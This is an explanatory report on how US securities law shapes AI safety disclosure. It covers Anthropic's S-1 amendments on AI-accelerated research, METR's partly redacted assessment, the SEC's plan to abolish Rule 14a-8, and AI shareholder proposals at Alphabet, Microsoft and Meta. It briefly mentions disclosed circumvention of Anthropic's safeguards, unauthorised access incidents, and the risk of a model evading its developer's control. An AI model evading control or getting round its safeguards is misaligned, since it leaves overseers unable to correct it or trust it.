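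The main published evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. These estimates come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, so they may not apply to messier work.

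Readers could not check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster.

METR released a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then, and that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR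 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's treatment of the subject in May, when it judged that the corresponding section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small staff survey.

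The difference between the two August versions resembles the kind of half-truth that courts look for under Rule 10b-5. An investor could argue that "less than two" misled readers because the company's own figure was 1.97. Anthropic could answer that 1.97 is less than two and that it sincerely believed the true figure was probably lower. Under *Omnicare*, that is a reasonable defence. But METR is surely right that "about two" would have been more informative to the public.

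Some people outside the assessment thought METR's published findings had already settled the question. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the findings showed Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, a report on the model's tests. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in its second amendment to the S-1, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the company met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two documents are compatible because the system card assesses one model and the amendment concerns the company's research as a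 whole. Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Its shares began trading nine days later.

### What the amendments added

The public learned from a paragraph in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company had met one of its own safety thresholds. Anthropic does not seem to have announced the determination anywhere else at the time. Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page two days later and found nothing about it.

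Section 11 plausibly explains the timing. A registration statement has to be accurate on the day it takes effect, so Anthropic had to keep correcting the text until then. After METR published its findings, the company and its underwriters would have found "may imminently meet" harder to defend, especially if staff had already decided that the company met the threshold. The news might well have come out anyway, since Anthropic's system card had promised more about acceleration soon. But Anthropic could choose when to publish that, while it had to settle the wording of the S-1 before selling any shares.

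The amendment gave investors little evidence for its conclusion. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Neither Item 105 nor Section 11 requires a company to publish such evidence.

The episode is also weaker evidence than it looks that securities law can make companies disclose bad news, because faster research, like a dangerous capability, can be good news for shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as describing a business plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A harder test of disclosure law would be a finding that could only lower the share price, such as a control failure unknown to customers. Nothing in Anthropic's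 S-1 clearly fits that description.

### SpaceX, xAI and Grok

SpaceX went public five months before Anthropic under the same rules, but its risk factors section was much shorter. TechSpot counts about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus, and those pages had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that AI safety was much less prominent in SpaceX's offering than in Anthropic's.

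Grok's best-known failures were public long before the offering. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI apologised. In early 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Millions of people could see both failures, so a prospectus could add only what they might cost. But outsiders often cannot detect dangerous capabilities without the developer's own tests.

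The structure of SpaceX also makes AI problems less likely to count as material. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of the company at $1 trillion. Suppose that a safety problem at xAI would have reduced its value by 10%:

$25 billion ÷ $250 billion = 10% of xAI on its own

$25 billion ÷ $1,250 billion = 2% of the combined company

An independent xAI would almost certainly have had to tell investors about a 10% loss. Lawyers for the combined company could at least argue that a 2% loss didn't have to be disclosed, even though the danger to everyone else is the same. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also benefit from this dilution, because most of their revenue comes from other products. Anthropic has no such dilution, which may be one reason its risk factors are so much more detailed than theirs.

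### Candour or self-protection

Mills calls Anthropic's filing an unusually candid warning. By her count, its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Ortutay reports that Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the transparency that US markets demand of listed companies.

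A long risk section is poor evidence of candour, however, because companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The finance professor Jay Ritter said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such lists are common in IPOs. To compensate for the length, Item 105 requires a summary of at most two pages when the section exceeds 15 pages.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treats controlling its models as a routine matter. The sentence about catastrophe begins "Concerns have been raised", which leaves open whether Anthropic shares them. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it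 understated how much it would sacrifice for safety.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that they have long charged the company with "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously powerful. A warning about human extinction can make a product seem more impressive, and it carries little legal risk because no investors would be left to sue if it came true.

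Both criticisms are about tone, which securities law hardly regulates. A better test of candour is whether Anthropic admitted specific things that had already gone wrong. By that standard it did better than Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do in their annual reports. It disclosed the four access incidents, the past circumvention of its safeguards and its failure to notice an earlier acceleration soon enough. Mowshowitz has the stronger case on what Anthropic believes. Its chief executive has publicly given a probability of disaster, and an investor would learn more about how the company sees its technology from that number than from "concerns have been raised".

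### What a company may say before an offering

The 1933 Act restricts what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares, because Congress wanted investors to rely on the prospectus and not on publicity. Until the company has publicly filed its registration statement, it generally may not offer its shares to the public, and the SEC treats any publicity that stirs up interest in them as a possible offer. After filing, the company may promote the offering, but written offers must meet the rules for a prospectus. These limits can cover press interviews. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to print the interview in its prospectus.

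A company may still announce that it plans an offering. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a notice that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The notice gave no price or number of shares. It cites Rule 135, which allows such announcements if they contain little more than the basic facts. Another SEC rule lets a private company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers and other non-investors.

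In principle, these limits could suppress safety information. A cautious lawyer might tell staff to postpone a paper on a model's good behaviour in case it looked like an advertisement for the shares. A company could also cite the "quiet period" to avoid answering awkward questions about an accident. Anthropic's conduct suggests that the rules do not require such silence. Within days of submitting its draft, it published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It reported the unauthorised access incidents in July and September, and it let METR publish its findings between the two amendments. These disclosures do not look like attempts to sell shares, although critics who see warnings about AI as marketing might disagree.

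Confidential submission probably kept more from the public than the publicity rules did. SEC staff could read Anthropic's draft from 1 June, but the public had no official version until 26 October. TechSpot reported that Reuters obtained an early version in September, with about 80 pages of risk factors. The law requires a company to publish its filings only 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. A developer that relied on its prospectus to disclose a safety problem could therefore leave the public uninformed for months while it discussed the wording with the SEC.

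### The comment letters and the first annual report

Nobody outside the process yet knows who asked for the changes to Anthropic's risk factors. SEC staff may have questioned the hypothetical wording, the underwriters' lawyers may have insisted on the admission about the past, or Anthropic may have made the changes on its own initiative. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers staff comments or updates the accounts, and that this one updated them with third-quarter results. An SEC request is therefore less likely, but still possible.

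The SEC's comment letters could settle this. The SEC publishes them on EDGAR, with the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review. Because the shares began trading on 19 November, the letters could appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. If SEC staff asked Anthropic how it measured the acceleration, its reply could contain more detail than the prospectus. But companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of their replies confidential, and Anthropic may want to keep these details from competitors, as it did when it redacted METR's evidence.

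Anthropic's next regular report will be its first 10-K, due by 31 March 2027. Its fiscal year ends on 31 December, and companies in the category it registered under have 90 days after that to file. It does not have to file a 10-Q before then because the prospectus already covered the third quarter. Until the 10-K is due, it has to report only sudden events that require an 8-K, and most AI safety problems do not require one.

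Rule 10b-5 will apply to the 10-K, and Section 11 could also apply if Anthropic sells more shares, because companies usually incorporate their latest annual report into the new registration statement. Another sale is realistic because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power. Investors will also be able to compare the 10-K with the three versions of the S-1 and see whether Anthropic explains the consequences of meeting its threshold. In the November amendment, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

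## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot, and the plan to end the rule

Companies choose what to say about their AI in a 10-K or prospectus, but a shareholder proposal lets an investor choose the subject, for example by asking for a report on how often a developer's safeguards have failed. Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has required companies to print qualifying proposals in their proxy statements and put them to a vote.

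On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, and it took public comments until 20 November. A final vote could come before the 2027 proxy season, the spring months when most companies hold their annual meetings, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points against the plan written on 1 December. Until the SEC votes, the rule remains in force.

### Filing a proposal

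Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most return a proxy card, which authorises someone else, usually the company's managers, to vote their shares as instructed. The SEC's chairman told Congress in 1943 that a shareholder at a meeting could now address only "the assembled proxies which are lying at the head of the table" (quoted in Ising, Mueller and colleagues, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, 2026). If the company prints a proposal in its own materials, every shareholder can read it before voting, and the proposer pays almost nothing.

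A proposal goes through these steps:

1. **Ownership.** The shareholder must have held voting shares continuously, worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Several small shareholders cannot add their holdings together. Before the SEC amended the rule in 2020, $2,000 or 1% of the shares for one year was enough, as an SEC guide explains.
2. **Text.** The proposal and its supporting statement can have at most 500 words in total. Each person can submit one proposal per meeting and must offer times to discuss it with the company.
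3. **Deadline.** For a regular annual meeting, the proposal must arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, according to Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*.
4. **Corrections.** If the shareholder has made a procedural mistake, such as omitting proof of ownership, the company has 14 days to point it out. The shareholder then has 14 days to correct it.
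5. **Exclusion.** A company that wants to leave the proposal out must send the SEC and the shareholder its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement.
6. **The vote.** Otherwise the company prints the proposal, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it. The ban on misleading proxy statements, which the investors in *TSC* relied on, covers those reasons too.

Microsoft shareholders will vote on a proposal of this kind on 8 December 2026. An order of Catholic nuns and 55 other shareholders want a report on whether Microsoft's checks stop customers, such as armed forces, from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

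Shareholders can resubmit a losing proposal if it won at least 5% of the vote on its first attempt, 15% on its second, and 25% on its third or any later attempt. If it falls short, the company can refuse proposals on substantially the same subject for three years. The Microsoft proposal received over 26% in 2025, enough to clear the highest threshold.

These thresholds are harder to meet at companies with dual-class shares, such as Alphabet and Meta, because of the founders' extra votes. Suppose a founder controls 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal. To reach 25% overall, the proposal needs:

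25% ÷ 40% = 62.5% of everyone else's votes

A proposal that most outside shareholders support could therefore still fail to qualify for another vote.

### What a company may leave out

Rule 14a-8 lists 13 grounds on which a company can exclude a proposal because of its content, and the company has to show that one of them applies. The table gives the grounds that matter most for AI, with invented proposals as examples.

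| Ground | A proposal the company could probably exclude |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Microsoft should report which AI tools its engineers use to write code |
| Micromanagement (part of the ordinary business ground) | Alphabet should run 12 named tests on every model and wait 90 days before releasing it |
| Already substantially implemented | Google should publish safety test results for its main models, when its model cards already contain them |
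| Little relevance to the company | A restaurant chain should report on the danger of AI-designed weapons |
| No power to carry it out | Microsoft should stop OpenAI from releasing a model |
| Improper under state law | Meta's board must stop training new models (an order, where a request might be allowed) |
| False or misleading | A supporting statement presents an invented accident as fact |

The "ordinary business" ground causes the most trouble for AI proposals. It is meant to leave daily management to managers, since shareholders who meet once a year cannot sensibly choose suppliers or schedule product releases. The SEC has long made an exception for proposals about a significant social policy issue. Since 1983 the SEC has also considered the subject of any report a proposal requests, so asking only for a report does not avoid this ground.

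A company can also exclude a proposal for micromanagement, even one on an important subject, if it demands too much detail or prescribes a method or a timetable. This makes it hard for shareholders to use a proposal to learn about a particular safety problem. A request for "a report on AI risks" will probably reach the ballot, but the company can answer it with generalities. Asking for the failure rate of each safeguard on each model would produce a useful answer, but the company could exclude that proposal much more easily.

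SEC staff applied both tests to AI in January 2024. Funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, had asked Apple and Disney to report on their use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. The Disney proposal also covered the board's role in overseeing AI. The companies argued that choosing technologies was part of their ordinary business. Staff refused to let them exclude the proposals, finding that the subject went beyond ordinary business and that the requests did not micromanage the companies. The decision made AI an acceptable subject for general transparency proposals but did not establish that shareholders could demand test results.

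### When an Anthropic shareholder could first file

Suppose someone bought $30,000 of voting shares in Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, and keeps all of them. She will have held them for a year on 19 November 2027, too late for the 2027 annual meeting. Whether she can file for the 2028 meeting depends on when Anthropic issues its proxy statement in 2027. If the date is 20 April 2027, the deadline for the following year is:

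20 April 2028 − 120 days = 22 December 2027

She would have just under five weeks to submit her proposal. If Anthropic instead issued the 2027 proxy statement before 18 March, the deadline would pass before she qualified, and she would have to wait for the 2029 meeting.

The 120-day formula does not apply if Anthropic holds no annual meeting in 2027, or if it moves the 2028 meeting by more than 30 days. The deadline would then be a reasonable time before the company starts printing and sending its materials, and the company would normally announce the date.

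Smaller investors have to wait longer. The table assumes that Anthropic issues its proxy statement around 20 April every year.

| Value of shares bought on 19 November 2026 | Earliest filing date | First annual meeting |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 or more | 19 November 2027 | 2028 |
| $15,000 to $25,000 | 19 November 2028 | 2029 |
| $2,000 to $15,000 | 19 November 2029 | 2030 |

The value can change in the meantime, and SEC staff have traditionally measured it by the highest share price in the 60 days before filing. If the $30,000 holding fell to $20,000, its owner would need to have held it for two years. An employee or early investor who owned voting shares before the offering may qualify sooner.

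An investor with $2,000 therefore cannot put a proposal about Anthropic's AI to a shareholder vote until 2030, by which time the company will probably have replaced its present models several times. The rule that sets these dates may itself end before then.

### How SEC staff withdrew from the process

Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", which said the staff would not recommend action against the company for doing so. These letters were not legally binding, but companies and shareholders generally followed them. In the 2025 season, shareholders submitted more than 802 proposals and companies made more than 378 no-action requests, according to Ising and colleagues.

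The SEC first made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In a February 2025 bulletin, staff withdrew 2021 guidance that let a social issue qualify if it mattered to society at large. The issue would now have to be significant to the particular company. Staff also revived older, stricter guidance on micromanagement. In June the SEC withdrew proposed amendments that would have narrowed some of the grounds for exclusion, as CFA Institute's *A Global Deregulation Agenda* (2025) describes.

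The February change probably matters more to a proposal at Disney than to one at Anthropic, because a film company can argue much more easily than an AI developer that AI is a small part of its business. The guidance on micromanagement is a bigger obstacle at AI developers, where shareholders have more reason to ask about specific tests.

A government shutdown then showed what could happen without staff letters. In August 2025, Microsoft had asked for permission to exclude a proposal from John Chevedden, a frequent filer, saying it had arrived late. When Microsoft learned that staff would not answer during the shutdown, it excluded the proposal without a staff response. In response, Chevedden urged shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee, according to the law firm BCLP.

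On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all requests to exclude proposals for the 2026 season, citing the government shutdown and a backlog of other filings. They would still answer requests claiming that state law did not allow the proposal at all. In other cases, a company could get a "no objection" letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, but staff would not check whether it did.

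Ising and colleagues report that companies excluded fewer proposals, even though this freedom would have let them exclude many more. A likely reason is that a staff letter had protected companies from criticism and, in practice, from most lawsuits, and no company wanted to be the test case without one. Shareholders sued more often than before, but Keel, May and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, count only six who went to court over an exclusion.

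Court rulings matter more without staff letters, and the best-known appeals ruling is discouraging for AI safety proposals. In *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2015), a church that owned Walmart shares wanted the board to oversee standards for selling products that especially endanger public safety, such as guns with high-capacity magazines. The Third Circuit let Walmart exclude the proposal because, the majority reasoned, choosing products is a retailer's core business, and a proposal that raises a policy issue can be excluded unless the issue is separable from those choices. An AI developer could make the same argument about choosing which models to release. SEC staff rejected the majority's approach later that year, but their view does not bind courts.

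SEC staff ended their role completely on 14 August 2026, when they stopped issuing "no objection" letters and answering claims about state law. Companies still have to give the 80-day notice and explain their reasons. If those reasons rest on state law, they must attach a lawyer's opinion. Keel and colleagues think the August announcement changed little in practice, because staff had never reviewed the company's argument before issuing those letters.

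### Why the SEC wants to abolish the rule

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule in October 2025 (Haynes Boone, 2026), and President Trump ordered the SEC to review it that December. The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in September 2026, arguing mainly that Congress had never authorised it.

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for their votes. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that this power does not include deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that the decision belongs to the state where the company is incorporated. He says that abolishing Rule 14a-8 would not end shareholder proposals, that states would write their own rules, and that competition to attract companies would encourage them to write good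 ones.

The SEC also gives policy reasons in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It considers many of the original justifications for the rule unproven or less convincing today. It thinks people now use the rule to influence companies in ways that were not intended, and that a federal rule has kept states from developing their own law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, agrees. It complains in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026) that "special interests" have exploited the rule at other shareholders' expense. In support, the Chamber can point out that ten proponents submitted a substantial majority of proposals in 2025.

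The legal argument has larger consequences than the policy reasons. A future SEC that disagreed about policy could bring the rule back, but if a court accepted that the SEC never had the authority for it, only Congress could.

### The objections

Investors who anticipated the plan defended the SEC's authority in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, submitted in summer 2026. They pointed out that Section 14(a) lets the SEC regulate proxy statements in the public interest and to protect investors, and that the SEC had reaffirmed its authority repeatedly since the 1970s. The wording of Section 14(a) can be read for or against that authority. The SEC's long and consistent practice is some evidence of what the statute means, but it may not be enough, because since 2024 federal courts have had to interpret ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency.

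According to McRitchie, the SEC expects ending the rule to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but gives no dollar value to any of the rule's benefits. A saving of $49,000 is trivial for a developer worth $1 trillion. The failure to value the benefits could also weaken the SEC's position in court. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down another SEC rule, on shareholders' right to nominate directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects.

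McRitchie, who opposes ending the rule, cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares gained about 1.3% when a proposal on corporate governance passed. That research concerns shareholders' rights, such as removing takeover defences, so it provides little evidence about the value of a report on AI safety. AI proposals also seldom pass.

In *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8*, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, makes a stronger case for allowing proposals at AI developers. It calls proposals a "pressure-release valve" for investors who hold shares in every large company and cannot sell when they are worried. Without proposals, these investors would have to sue, campaign against directors or pay for a rival set of proxy materials. A pension fund is less likely to take these steps to obtain a safety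 report than to challenge a failing business strategy.

Ending the rule would also remove a public record of proposals that journalists and researchers use as a source. For AI developers, that record also includes the board's reply, which often describes what the company already does about the risk. Over a dozen state treasurers told the SEC that its changes would diminish "corporate transparency and accountability", according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

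In their petition, the investors asked the SEC to consider a compromise that would keep the federal rule but end staff letters, ESG Dive reports. That has been the situation in practice since August. The 2026 season gives the idea some support, because companies mostly kept printing proposals without staff guidance. But one season is not much evidence, and companies may have been cautious because they expected the SEC to change the rule soon.

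### How companies could vote on proposals they leave out

Shareholders can already bring some proposals to a meeting without Rule 14a-8, by notifying the company in advance and sending out their own proxy materials. This is expensive, but if they send the materials to holders of enough shares to pass the proposal, the company cannot, under Rule 14a-4(c), use its general authority to vote other people's proxies against it. To vote those shares on the proposal, the company has to list it on its own proxy card and let shareholders choose. In 2024 two unions used this method to put five proposals on the ballot at Warrior Met Coal, a mining company.

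The SEC wants to change that rule too. As WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains, a company could leave such a proposal off its card and still vote the proxies it holds, if it did three things:

- describe the proposal briefly in the proxy statement and say how it intends to vote;
- refer to that description on the proxy card;
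- provide a box that shareholders can tick to withhold their votes from the company on the matter.

One box would be enough, no matter how many proposals the company left out. A shareholder who did not notice the box would in effect vote with management.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Shareholders with 100 million votes return a union's card in favour of an AI safety report, and shareholders with 800 million return the company's card. Of those 800 million, 250 million would support the report if the company's card let them, and the rest would oppose it. Under the present rule, the company lists the proposal, and support is:

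(100 + 250) ÷ 900 = 39%

Under the new rule, the company leaves it off. Shareholders with 50 million votes tick the box, and the company votes the other 750 million against:

100 ÷ (100 + 750) = 12%

The shareholders' opinions are the same in both cases, but the board could dismiss the second result much more easily. In its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC discusses two alternatives that would reduce this effect but proposes neither. One would reverse the default, so that silence no longer counts as consent, and the other would require a separate box for each proposal.

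Atkins defends the change as giving shareholders more control, because they currently cannot stop a company from voting their shares on a proposal whose proponent has not sent out enough materials. The change would help shareholders who read their proxy cards carefully. But ticking the box would only let them withhold support from management, and they would still need the proponent's card to vote for the proposal.

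A companion SEC proposal would also end notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file on EDGAR to argue for or against a ballot item. The Catholic investors' supporters used one in October to make their case against Microsoft. Investors could still publish such arguments elsewhere, but the public would no longer find them beside the company's own filings.

### What Delaware and Texas law would leave in place

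Without Rule 14a-8, a shareholder's rights would depend on state law and the company's bylaws. According to the Pulitzer Center, no US state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals in their materials.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, allows an annual meeting to deal with "proper business" but does not settle whether that includes non-binding requests. The leading case, *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), concerned a binding proposal by a union pension fund to change the bylaws of CA, a software company, to make the company reimburse certain shareholders for the cost of contesting board elections. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was a proper subject for a vote, but that the bylaw would be unlawful because it could force directors to spend money against the company's interests.

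A bylaw forcing Anthropic to publish every dangerous test result would probably fail because Delaware law gives the board the power to manage the company. A non-binding request avoids this conflict, but Delaware has not settled whether such requests are proper business for shareholders. If a court decided they were not, Anthropic could refuse them unless its bylaws allowed them.

Texas has clearer rules, and they favour companies. A 2025 law lets eligible companies accept proposals only from shareholders who have held at least $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the total, for six months. The shareholders must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. If SpaceX, a Texas company worth more than $1 trillion, adopted these limits, the practical minimum would be $1 million, or 500 times the lowest federal threshold, because 3% of its shares would cost over $30 billion. A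 large pension fund could easily afford a $1 million stake, but the religious orders and individuals who file many proposals often could not.

It is uncertain how far such limits apply while Rule 14a-8 exists, because nobody has settled when the federal rule overrides state law. Abolishing the rule would resolve the question in the companies' favour.

Companies could also choose to give shareholders access through their own bylaws, as many did after the 2011 ruling on director nominations. The SEC did not bring its rule back, but McRitchie notes that the number of companies that let shareholders nominate directors in the company's materials rose from six to about 800. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because investors obtained many of those bylaws by filing proposals under Rule 14a-8.

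### Microsoft's agreement

Microsoft has already made a temporary promise of this kind. A week after the SEC announced its plan, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to keep those rights until the end of 2027, whatever happens to the federal rule. The agreement settled a proposal by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). The group's campaign shows that support for Rule 14a-8 extends beyond the environmental and religious investors critics usually think of.

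Microsoft usually holds its annual meeting in December, so the promise should cover one more round of AI proposals after the vote on 8 December 2026. If the SEC abolishes the rule and Microsoft does not renew its promise, proposals for the 2028 meeting would depend on its bylaws and the law of Washington state, where it is incorporated.

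## AI proposals and votes at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have voted on more than a dozen AI proposals since 2023 and passed none. None of the main proposals asked for safety test results, a record of incidents or an assessment of whether the company could lose control of a model. The results so far give only a rough idea of how much support such a request would get and how much the founders' votes would reduce it.

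### The proposals since 2023

Shareholder proposals on AI were still new in autumn 2023, when Intelligize's *AI Safety at Corporations a Concern for Biden, Shareholders* described early ones at Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. The table lists the main AI votes at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta since then.

| Meeting | Sponsor | Request | Subject | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital and others | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Misinformation | 21% |
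| Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, 2024 | Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and others | Much the same report | Misinformation | No majority |
| Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | As You Sow | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | Environment | 8.8% in 2025 |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | Data sourcing | 13.4% |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same report | Data sourcing | 9.9%, then 10.2% |
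| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | The same report | Data sourcing | 12.3%, then 12.2% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | 60 shareholders | Report on whether its checks stop customers from using AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Human rights and military use | 26.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Misinformation | 9.3% |
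| Alphabet, June 2026 | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | Board oversight | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use in AI development | Environment | 1.5% |
| Microsoft, 8 December 2026 | A Catholic order and 55 other shareholders | The human rights report again | Human rights and military use | Vote due |

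The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's proxy statement and the 8-K that reported the results. The Meta figures come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, which is a firm that recommends how institutional investors should vote.

Microsoft ignores abstentions when it calculates vote percentages, while Alphabet includes them in the total, which lowers the percentage. Microsoft's 2025 proposal for a human rights report would have received 25.8% under Alphabet's method.

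Support for two other proposals at Microsoft's 2025 meeting varied widely. A request for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records won 27.5%. A proposal on how Microsoft oversees the risk that its generative AI is biased against religious or political views won 0.7%.

### What shareholders wanted to know

Early proposals mainly concerned misinformation. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, and its partners asked each company to assess the risks to its business and the public from its role in spreading AI-generated falsehoods. They also asked what the company was doing about the problem and how well that was working. By 2025 the most frequent request concerned training data, and environmental proposals had become more common as the companies built more data centres. Glass Lewis also mentions proposals on AI in advertising,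 discrimination and deepfakes.

The misinformation and human rights proposals come closest to AI safety, because both concern whether a company's safeguards work. But a developer could respond to either without publishing any test results. None of the requests in the table covers a model that can break into networks, help someone make a weapon or evade its developer's control.

One reason is who files the proposals. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, religious, labour-linked and values-based investors filed six of the ten shareholder proposals, and conservative groups filed the other four. They mostly applied existing concerns, such as privacy, climate change and free speech, to AI. No sponsor in the table specialises in AI safety. The ban on micromanagement probably also discourages detailed technical requests.

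### Microsoft and the misuse of its services

In their proposal at Microsoft, published by IPJC (2026), the Catholic investors ask how effectively the company prevents, identifies and addresses misuse by customers, including violations of the laws of war. They allow Microsoft to omit proprietary information and ask it to keep the cost reasonable.

The sponsors' main example is the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the company's first review failed to identify that the military was misusing it. After journalists reported the misuse, a second review found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft published a summary of that review in June 2026. The sponsors complain that the summary does not explain how the reviewers worked or whether the military used the data to choose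 targets, and that the steps Microsoft promised have no deadlines.

Microsoft's board opposed the proposal when it first came to a vote in 2025. A month before the meeting, the company published *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), a supplement to its proxy statement that described a new review portal and further due diligence steps. GeekWire reported that JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, also opposed the proposal and said it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel.

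Shareholders cast 1.34 billion votes for the proposal and 3.74 billion against. The sponsors held only about $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion, so almost all the support came from other investors. The sponsors of the 2026 version hold nearly four times as much, or about 0.01% of the company.

A safety proposal could copy this proposal's structure by asking a developer to assess how well its tests identify dangerous capabilities before it releases a model, without prescribing which tests to run. Microsoft's case also shows the weakness of that approach, since the company has already published a summary of a review and the people who asked for an explanation consider the summary too vague.

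### Meta and its training data

The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal is a request that Meta assess the risks to its operations and finances, and to the public, of using other people's data unethically or improperly to develop, train and run its AI. The Microsoft version, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, includes a request for yearly updates.

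NLPC, the sponsor, argues that developers may need more data than is publicly available on the internet. In its *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025), which it submitted to Microsoft, NLPC warns that developers may turn to personal information collected online, copyrighted works or confidential business information that users have provided.

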